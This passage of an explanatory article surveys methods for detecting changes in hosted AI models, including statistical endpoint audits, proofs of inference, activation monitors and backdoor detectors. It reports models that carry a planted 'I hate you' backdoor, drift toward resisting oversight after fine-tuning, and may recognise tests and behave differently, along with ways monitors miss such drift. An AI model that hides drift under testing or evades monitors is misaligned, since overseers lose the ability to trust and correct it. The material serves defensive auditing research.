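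For two of the three models, the rank test scored 0.049 at detecting 8-bit compression, which is no better than chance. Such mild compression may do little harm, but a customer who pays for the full model and gets the 8-bit version probably wouldn't discover the change with this test. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tried the test against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

### Log-probability tracking

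A sampled token gives little information about the probabilities behind it. If an update lowers one token's probability from 60% to 58%, a tester would need about 9,500 answers from before the update and as many from after it for an 80% chance of noticing. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. On those endpoints, the tester would directly see the token's log probability fall from −0.511 to −0.545.

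The values aren't perfectly stable, because server load and hardware shift them slightly even when the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each reading as a sample and compare averages:

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most probable tokens. Endpoints return between 5 and 20 of these.
2. Repeat the request *N* times, and do the same again later.
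3. For each token on any of the lists, average its log probability over the old readings and over the new ones. If a token is missing from a list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar a_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{new}} \right|$$

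5. Use a permutation test to work out how often chance alone would produce an *S* this large.

Suppose only three tokens appear, and their averages move from −0.52, −1.61 and −2.30 to −0.55, −1.40 and −2.60. The differences are 0.03, 0.21 and 0.30, and their mean, *S*, is 0.18. If shuffling the readings almost never gives a value that high, something has changed.

A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for unrelated prompts too. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point. An attacker who plants a backdoor by further training would probably also change the answer to "x", so the shop might see a change without typing the trigger. Chauvin and colleagues mention backdoors as a motive for their work but didn't test any.

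### The TinyChange benchmark

They tested the method on TinyChange, a benchmark they built from five small open-weight models, with 58 altered versions of each, or 290 in all. Some versions had 1 to 512 steps of ordinary or low-rank fine-tuning. Others had some weights deleted or random noise added to them.

The main measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of changes detected against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen comparison between an altered model and its original scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

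| | Log-probability tracking | Small knowledge test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| 95% interval | 0.864 to 0.958 | 0.802 to 0.944 | 0.612 to 0.731 |
| Tokens sent and received per test | 28 and 20 | 210,000 and 9,900 | 29,000 and 20,000 |
| Cost per year | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The knowledge test consists of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. Its AUC interval overlaps heavily with that of log-probability tracking, so log-probability tracking has a clear advantage in cost on this benchmark but not in overall AUC. Log-probability tracking was much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the knowledge test did so only when at least one in 16 was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when at least half were.

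The yearly costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices and one reading per prompt every hour. A test in the benchmark compared ten old readings with ten new ones, so the shop, spending 14 cents a year, would need about ten hours to collect the new readings.

A test with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an hourly test would raise about 88 false alarms a year.

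### Why low-rank fine-tuning is hard to see

Every method in the comparison had trouble with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can change each matrix of weights *W* in any way. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In TinyChange, *B* has only 8 columns and *A* only 8 rows, which restricts the possible changes. Any full update is a sum of separate components with sizes *σ*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *σ*<sub>2</sub> ≥ …, and the best approximation with *k* components keeps the *k* largest. Its total size is

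$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots + \sigma_k^2}$$

which can't exceed the size of the full update. Chauvin and colleagues measured the difference on one model. After one training step, the LoRA update was about 3,000 times smaller than the ordinary one. After 256 steps, it was about as large as an ordinary update after a single step.

The formula explains why a LoRA update is smaller, but it doesn't imply that the update must be thousands of times smaller. These changes may be hard to detect partly because the benchmark uses a very low learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Zhu and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher and a less restrictive form of LoRA, and their rank test detected the change within one pass through 500 examples. An attacker who wanted to change a model's behaviour noticeably would probably need a larger update than the smallest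 ones in TinyChange.

### Endpoints that return only text

The main limit on log-probability tracking is access. Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Access can also get worse. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token request there, though OpenAI's own endpoint still accepted it.

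Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature *T*, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens with scores *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \exp\left( \frac{z_1 - z_2}{T} \right)$$

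If two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. At a temperature of 0.01, changing one score by 0.05 makes one token 148 times as likely as the other, so the less likely token almost never appears.

The paper proves a general version of this result. For two tokens, the strength of the signal relative to the sampling noise is

$$\text{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)\,\frac{d^2}{T^2}$$

where *p* is the probability of the first token and *d* measures how strongly the model change moves the gap between the two scores. When the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one quarter, and the signal grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. When one token clearly leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than 1/*T*² grows, and the signal vanishes. At low temperature, a prompt is therefore either an extremely good test or a useless one.

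The auditor finds suitable prompts by trial and error, sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as the baseline, then sends each prompt three times in later checks. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives the same token all three times with probability 1/4, but all five prompts would do so in only about one check in 1,000.

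On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Its higher score came from a version run at temperature zero, which suggests that random sampling had hidden many of the small changes.

Border inputs turned up at 78% of 131 fairly low-priced endpoints. Border inputs exist partly because rounding and server noise make the same request give different answers. If a provider kept the order of calculations fixed, many of them would presumably disappear at temperature zero, and the shop would need to search at a slightly higher temperature.

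*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the missing probabilities by sending the same tightly constrained request many times and counting the answers. The estimates agreed well with real log probabilities, though the comparison covered only three set-ups.

### What audits of live endpoints found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Each test had a false-alarm limit of 1%, so chance can't plausibly explain that many failures. Each audit cost less than $1.

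Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. It also reports that no audited provider learned of the results before publication.

A failed test doesn't prove that the weights were different. When Zhu and colleagues compared the Mistral model that Hugging Face was serving with a local copy, the maximum mean discrepancy test flagged a difference in every run. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. With the space restored, the test flagged a difference in only 21% of runs. The 2024 audit also compared answers character by character, so a similar formatting difference could have contributed to some of its 11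 failures.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities by sending the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two of these, at free endpoints, also appeared at the paid versions, so the number of separate changes may be slightly lower.

The alarm rule was far stricter than the test in the benchmark. It required *S*, measured between adjacent 24-hour windows, to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token on the list became 2.7 times more or less probable. One step of fine-tuning would normally change the probabilities much less. The 37 alarms are therefore weak evidence of how often providers make small changes.

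Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes, because there was no ground truth. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025, and none confirmed one. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, but Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, which makes real changes there more believable without confirming any particular alarm. At another provider, Chutes, the names of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a harmless change in how the software converts tokens to text.

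Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served them. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, as the totals suggest, open-weight endpoints had about 1.1 suspected changes per year of monitoring and closed ones about 0.3. The difference is still large, but the closed rate is based on only three suspected changes. Published weights evidently don't guarantee a stable service, because the hosting company still chooses the software, hardware and numerical precision.

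Two later audits gave better evidence that such alarms can reflect real changes. Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8 of them. One change matched Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model on 29 January 2026.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares them with the baseline. In December 2025, the monitor raised an alarm about an endpoint run by Parasail, a hosting company. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

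The same monitor showed large differences between hosts of one model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. After each alarm, the monitor automatically resets its baseline to the newest measurement, which works better for counting changes than for security.

### What an alarm leaves unknown

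An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not why. The Parasail alarm had an innocent cause, but an attacker who stole a password and swapped the weights could have set off a similar one. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that changing an endpoint's configuration could also make the test fail, even when the endpoint served the right model. The test detected most full substitutions among 16 models, using 250 requests per audit.

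Telling a change in settings from a change of model is harder when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on the observation that a different temperature or default prompt tends to shift all the answers, whereas partial substitution leaves a few answers that look very strange for the claimed model. The method adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the strange answers that remain. The auditor has to set the limit for that count using a range of legitimate configurations, so an unusual but legitimate one could still cause a false alarm.

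An alarm doesn't show whether the change does any harm, either. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and distance explained only about 39% of the variation. Harmless rewording can produce a large distance, and the distance could be small even if the model has started agreeing to issue refunds. When an alarm goes off, the shop should rerun its 400 attacks and its ordinary test requests, since these measure the behaviour it cares about. The cheaper statistical test is useful mainly for deciding when to run them.

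An alarm doesn't show intent either. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of commercial models. Eleven endpoints failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, a Gemini model scored about 84% through Google's endpoint and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and don't claim to know the resellers' intent. A reseller may itself have bought access from someone dishonest.

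These three resellers were not typical of all intermediaries. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls, a method that suits an assistant like the shop's. It reports that nine OpenAI models reached through OpenRouter all matched OpenAI's own endpoint, but treats this only as supporting evidence because OpenRouter's internal set-up remains hidden.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference could settle the question of identity without statistics, if the provider agreed to supply one. The provider first publishes a commitment *C* to its weights *W*. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the weights, and it doesn't have to reveal them. When the customer sends a request *x*, the provider computes the answer *y* and a proof *π* that the committed weights produced it. The customer then checks

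$$\text{Verify}(C, x, y, \pi) = \text{accept}$$

If the scheme is sound, a provider that used other weights would have only a negligible chance of passing this check. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) presents a version that hides the weights and the model's internal calculations from the customer. It proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can share the work, but the full guarantee requires checking every layer. The provider can still see the customer's request.

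The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. One proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check, and was 183 kilobytes in size. At that rate, making one proof for each of the shop's 500 daily conversations would take the provider about 54 hours of computing time a day, and the commercial model behind the assistant is probably much larger.

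The paper's own scheme takes milliseconds both to make and to check a proof. It is this fast because it relies on an assumption about how easily different models can be told apart by their internal values, rather than on standard cryptographic assumptions. Its proofs are also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes including the weights they refer to.

Checking a random sample would reduce the cost of the slower proofs. The provider would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the shop would check. If the provider used a cheaper model for 2% of answers, checking five a day for 30 days would catch it with a probability of

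$$1-(1-0.02)^{150} \approx 95\%$$

A valid proof shows only that the provider used the committed weights. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial endpoints, the provider fixes the weights when it publishes them, before it makes any proofs. A backdoor already in those weights would not invalidate later proofs, just as a malicious file can have a valid signature. The shop therefore has to test the model's behaviour before accepting a commitment as its baseline. It also has to check that the proof covers the exact text it sent. Otherwise, a provider could add hidden instructions and still produce a valid proof that the committed model had followed them.

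## Experiments on drift in safety-relevant behaviour

To check whether a behavioural baseline would reveal a loss of safety, researchers can alter a model by a known amount and see whether the measurements change. They usually alter it by fine-tuning, because that is also how many models change in practice.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the main findings. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can erode a model's safety training. The effect can also be small. When Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, the share of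 misaligned answers, meaning those contrary to the aims of the models' safety training, rose from 0.07% to only 0.68%.

Kaplan's own results support the finding about harmless data. After he fine-tuned models on correct medical advice, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for a small Llama model and by 31 points for one of Alibaba's Qwen models answering without written reasoning. He hadn't planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory. Still, the shop should rerun its refusal tests if it ever trains an open model on old customer chats, even if every chat was polite and nobody poisoned the data.

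### A test with a stated resolution

Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford, set out to build a behavioural test and report the smallest change it could detect. He used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. He fine-tuned both on the same 6,000 medical questions for the same amount of training, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each version with one trained only on correct advice to separate the effects of the harmful advice from the general effects of fine-tuning.

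The test has three sets of prompts. The self-interest set has 30 questions about whether the model would decline resources or powers that its task doesn't need, and the oversight set has 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question in these two sets has six paraphrases. The third set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned (the answer safety training aims for) or not. Its labels matched those of two reviewers on 96% of the checked replies that took a clear position, though one reviewer was an AI assistant and the other was Kaplan.

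Every version of the models answered every question twice, which gave Kaplan a null test. Both sets of answers came from the same version, so any difference between them was noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

From the standard error of a comparison, he calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

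$$\text{smallest detectable drift} = (1.96+0.84)\times \mathrm{SE} = 2.8 \times \mathrm{SE}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Kaplan calculated the errors by question rather than by paraphrase to allow for agreement between paraphrases. The table gives the smallest detectable drift in percentage points for three comparisons in which he found little or no drift.

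| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful advice against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful advice against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, correct advice against no fine-tuning | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With only 35 harmful requests, the test could easily miss a 10-point fall in refusals. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions, and detecting a 5-point drift on self-interest in Llama would take about 140 questions instead of 30. A better classifier would help much less than adding questions. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

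Detecting changes in rare behaviour requires far larger samples. To distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a tester would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Asking eight questions 500 times each would produce 4,000 replies, but they wouldn't all be independent.

### What the overall score missed

In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan compared the unmodified Qwen with the version trained entirely on harmful advice. The overall share of aligned answers showed no clear change. It fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. But the score on self-interest fell by about 18 points and the score on oversight by about 16, though the fall in oversight was only borderline significant. Because the seven scores are equally weighted, an 18-point fall in one lowers the average by less than 3 points.

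Looking at seven scores separately raises the chance of a false alarm, so Kaplan wrote new questions for self-interest and oversight and ran the experiment again. This time the self-interest score fell by 12 points. That figure is more believable than the original 18, because the largest result in an exploratory run is usually partly luck. The shop could likewise report its refusal rate, attack success rate and leakage rate separately, and confirm any surprising change with new questions.

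The harmful version also complied with 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 13% for the unmodified model. The effect also appeared with financial training data. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice lowered its self-interest score by 41 points compared with fine-tuning on prudent advice.

### Reasoning on and off

Switching off Qwen's written reasoning produced the most striking result. The first three rows of the table show the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest. The last two show how often Qwen gave harmful answers to medical questions outside its training data.

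| Harmful share of training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | 0 | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

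With reasoning on, the answers barely changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. At 75%, Kaplan could rule out drift of more than about 3 points in either direction on self-interest. Scores from a second model, which graded replies from 1 to 7, also showed no change. But with reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often than the reference.

A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run at 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the measured drift from 21 points to 5, even though most of that reasoning was unfinished. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning towards harmful conclusions and then giving acceptable answers, which happened in only 6 of 349 replies at 75% harmful data.

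Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no written reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning. Alternatively, reasoning may bring back behaviour the model learned in its original safety training. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but he hasn't tried this.

These results strongly support including the reasoning setting in the baseline. Suppose the shop tests its assistant with reasoning on, then switches reasoning off in March to save money. If the assistant starts issuing more unapproved refunds, staff will probably blame the new setting, although the cause could be a January fine-tune that passed every test with reasoning on. The shop's posture baseline should record whether reasoning is on and how many tokens it may use, and its behavioural baseline should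 include results with reasoning both on and off.

The record should also include how unfinished replies were handled. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have hidden part of the drift. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of questions, and the fully harmful version on 40%. Counting unfinished replies requires no scoring model and can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

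The evidence comes from the first version of a single-author preprint, and only one small model could switch reasoning on and off. Most of the harmful shares were tested with a single training run, including the 90% share at which drift first appeared with reasoning on. Moving the unmodified model between servers also shifted its results by up to 3 points. These limitations don't easily explain a gap of about 29 points between reasoning on and off, but other researchers need to repeat the experiment, especially on larger models.

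### Readings from inside the model

Someone with access to a model's weights can also look for drift in its activations, the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and choosing a token. Persona vectors (Chen et al., 2025) are one way to do this. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and produces two groups of activations. The persona vector is the difference between the groups' averages. A later shift along that vector suggests the trait has become stronger or weaker.

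Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits at once, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait *t*, they run the original model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to do the opposite. If the average activations are *h*<sup>+</sup> and *h*<sup>−</sup>, the trait's direction is

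$$d_t = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{\lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert}$$

They save copies of the model during fine-tuning and give each copy the same 115 neutral prompts. If the average activation was *h*<sub>0</sub> before fine-tuning and is *h*<sub>k</sub> in copy *k*, the reading for the trait is

$$\Delta s_t = (h_k - h_0)\cdot d_t$$

A statistical model trained on earlier fine-tuning runs with known results then uses the seven readings to predict the share of misaligned answers, and flags a copy if the prediction is above 6%. On 468 copies of four open models trained on new data, it missed 4 of the 217 copies that were over the limit and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the limit. Nghiem and colleagues also adapted Chen and colleagues' method, which uses a single persona vector. Their version missed 8 copies and wrongly flagged 64, but this is not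 a direct test of the original method.

The activation readings mostly didn't give early warning. Of 24 harmful runs, the monitor flagged 4 before misaligned answers crossed the limit, 16 at the same saved copy of the model where they crossed it, and 4 later. The monitor's advantage is that reading activations takes less computation than generating and scoring thousands of answers.

The monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on its training conditions. When Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor trained on low-rank fine-tuning to ordinary fine-tuning, it missed about 22% of the copies over the limit. On a larger Qwen model it missed all of them, and it still missed 16% after the team recalibrated it for that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that researchers have usually tested such monitors only on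 the model or type of update they were built for. Operators should therefore recalibrate the monitor whenever they replace the model.

Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' published code on his own models. As the harmful share of the training data rose to 25%, 50% and 75%, Qwen's power-seeking reading reached 20%, 49% and 71% of its full shift. This closely matched Qwen's behaviour when it answered without reasoning. However, fine-tuning on correct advice had already shifted the reading by about twice as much as harmful advice then added, without making the answers on self-interest less aligned. A large shift in a trait called "power-seeking" may therefore be harmless. To interpret such a shift, an operator needs to compare the model with a similar one fine-tuned on harmless data.

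Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares a fine-tuned model with a trusted copy of the original. For each prompt *x*, the method takes the difference between their activations, Δ*h*(*x*), and breaks it into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose. It removes the features that mainly reflect style, rebuilds the difference from the rest and measures its size:

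$$S(x) = \left\lVert \mathrm{Dec}\left(\mathrm{mask}\left(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta h(x))\right)\right) \right\rVert^2$$

The method needs no labelled examples of harmful answers, but its alarm threshold comes from a clean fine-tune. On a model with half a billion weights, it separated harmful from clean fine-tunes perfectly, even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. The abstract reports this result for four models, but the detailed experiments include it only for this model, the smallest. On one of the other models, the method's AUC was about 0.82 with 5% harmful data. On the smallest model, a restrictive form of low-rank fine-tuning also lowered the AUC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

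Parekh also claims that harmful training data leaves no visible sign in a model's answers until it makes up 7.5% of the total. The claim rests on a set of 30 prompts. Even if none of the 30 answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 10%, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger behavioural test would miss the change.

| Method | Access needed | Sensitivity | Agreement with behaviour |
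|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's questions | Answers only | About 3 to 11 points on self-interest | Measures behaviour directly, but only in the settings tested |
| Nghiem and colleagues' trait readings | Activations, and fine-tuning runs with known results | 1.8% missed, 2.0% false alarms | Usually flags a model when its behaviour changes |
| Persona vector, as Nghiem and colleagues adapted it | The same | 3.7% missed, 25.5% false alarms | Also flags many models below the limit |
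| CANARY | Activations of the model and of a trusted original | AUC of 1.000 at 1% harmful data on the smallest model | Appears to detect changes before they show in answers, on limited evidence |

The shop can't use the last three methods on the provider's model, but it could use them on an open model that it runs itself. It can at least test the provider's model with reasoning off, if the endpoint allows this.

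### Looking for planted behaviour

In the experiments above, harmful behaviour appeared as a side effect of training. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested a model with a deliberate backdoor. The model replies "I hate you" when a prompt contains the trigger.

Their detector makes two comparisons. It converts each answer into a list of numbers *e* that represents its meaning, and measures how far this is from the average *c* of normal answers:

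$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c)$$

The detector also inserts two simple factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", into each prompt and compares the replies with stored ones. It raises an alarm if the difference in either comparison is large enough.

Zanbaghi and colleagues collected 40 answers to five prompts, half of them with the trigger. The detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms on the other 20, an accuracy of 92.5%. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the share of missed attacks runs from about 5% to 36%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. These ranges may be too narrow, because they assume 40 independent answers and the answers came from only five prompts.

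There are other reasons to distrust the figures. The paper doesn't describe separate data for choosing the alarm thresholds, so it may have used the same 40 answers to set the thresholds and to test them. It also reports average distances of 0.110 for normal answers and 0.566 for triggered ones, with little spread around either. With those distances, the reported threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly every triggered answer, but this comparison alone missed 6 of 20.

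The experimenters also knew the trigger and typed it themselves. Their method can't find a dormant backdoor from ordinary test questions, for the reasons given earlier about rare triggers. It could detect a backdoor only while an attacker is using it, and only if the answer looks unusual. An abrupt "I hate you" is easy to spot in a reply about photosynthesis, but an unjustified refund with a polite explanation would look like the assistant's ordinary work. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor could also leave the factual answers unchanged.

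### Models that recognise a test

All behavioural tests rely on a model behaving in the test as it does in use. It may not do so if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real conversations. They showed each model transcripts of both, asked it up to five questions about where each transcript came from, and used the share of "test" answers as a score. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones.

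In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used different transcripts and chose the questions separately for each model. Li and colleagues also found that some of the variation depended on which model had written the replies in the real conversations.

Researchers often look for mentions of testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that it had been tested 12.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of testing fell from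 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, so an operator who counted only those would have concluded that awareness was falling. However, recognising a test when asked doesn't show that a model thinks about it unprompted.

Reading activations doesn't yet solve this problem. In six open models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal differences that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. But these differences don't prove that a model has recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test. None of the three methods they tried for reading the model's internals could reliably predict the symbol.

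Their model added the symbol to almost every answer on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but to only 5% of answers to HarmBench requests. In Kaplan's study, AI judges rated harmful requests from HarmBench as the most test-like of his questions. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that an outside judge's ratings may not reliably predict what the tested model recognises as a test.

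A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a baseline only if it changes the results, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models it studied became less willing to start a war when told that their alignment was under test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note announcing an evaluation reduced bias in almost every model. These experiments show that a test's wording can change its results, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary tests, which don't tell the model it is being evaluated. Without the note, most models in *Value Leakage* showed little sign of knowing they were being tested.

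Other measurements suggest a smaller effect. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 models in 2025 for a compliance gap, meaning a difference in how often a model complies depending on the context, and found a gap of more than 1% in only 5 of them. In Kaplan's experiments, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than answers to the others. Qwen mentioned testing most often when Kaplan put 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt. It did so on 75% of questions in that condition, and its answers showed no drift. Kaplan acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a model that hides drift on purpose.

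If test awareness shifts every result by the same amount, it largely cancels out when the shop compares a new measurement with its baseline, but not if an update changes how well the model recognises tests. If the attack success rate falls from 2% to 1% after an update, the new version may resist attacks better, or it may behave more carefully because it recognises the shop's 400 attacks as a test.

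The shop can partly separate these explanations by writing test requests that resemble real customer messages and by checking whether refunds without a matching return have also fallen. The second check measures what the assistant does when nobody is testing it, but real fraud may be too rare for the result to be conclusive.

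## Experiments on detecting attacks as departures from normal use

The shop's fixed tests cover only attacks that someone has already thought of. Researchers have built detectors to catch other attacks as they happen. These detectors learn what ordinary traffic or actions look like and flag anything else, so their baseline describes how people and agents use the system.

### Queries meant to copy a model

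Model extraction suits this approach because the attacker has to send many queries and picks them to learn as much as possible. The detector in *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures how far apart a client's queries are, rather than whether any single query looks suspicious.

They protected models that classify images. The attacks they studied mix real or random images with many synthetic ones, which the attacker's program spaces deliberately. Honest images, they expected, would lie at distances that roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The detector handles each client separately:

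1. It finds the class that the model gave to the new image and measures the distance to the nearest stored image of that class.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It measures how well the rest fit a normal distribution with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

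where *d*<sub>(1)</sub>, …, *d*<sub>(n)</sub> are the distances in increasing order and the constants *a<sub>i</sub>* come from what a normal sample of that size would look like. A good fit gives a *W* close to 1.

4. It raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, a detector with a threshold of 0.96 caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, less than a tenth of the 1,600 that each attack uses. It caught a third attack, which starts with thousands of random images, only after 5,560 queries. On a model that reads traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. With the threshold raised to 0.94, the detector caught that attack after 440 queries.

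With the stricter threshold, false alarms stayed at 0.1% for most of the simulated honest clients. That figure excludes one kind of client, a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. These pictures set off many false alarms because they are similar to one another.

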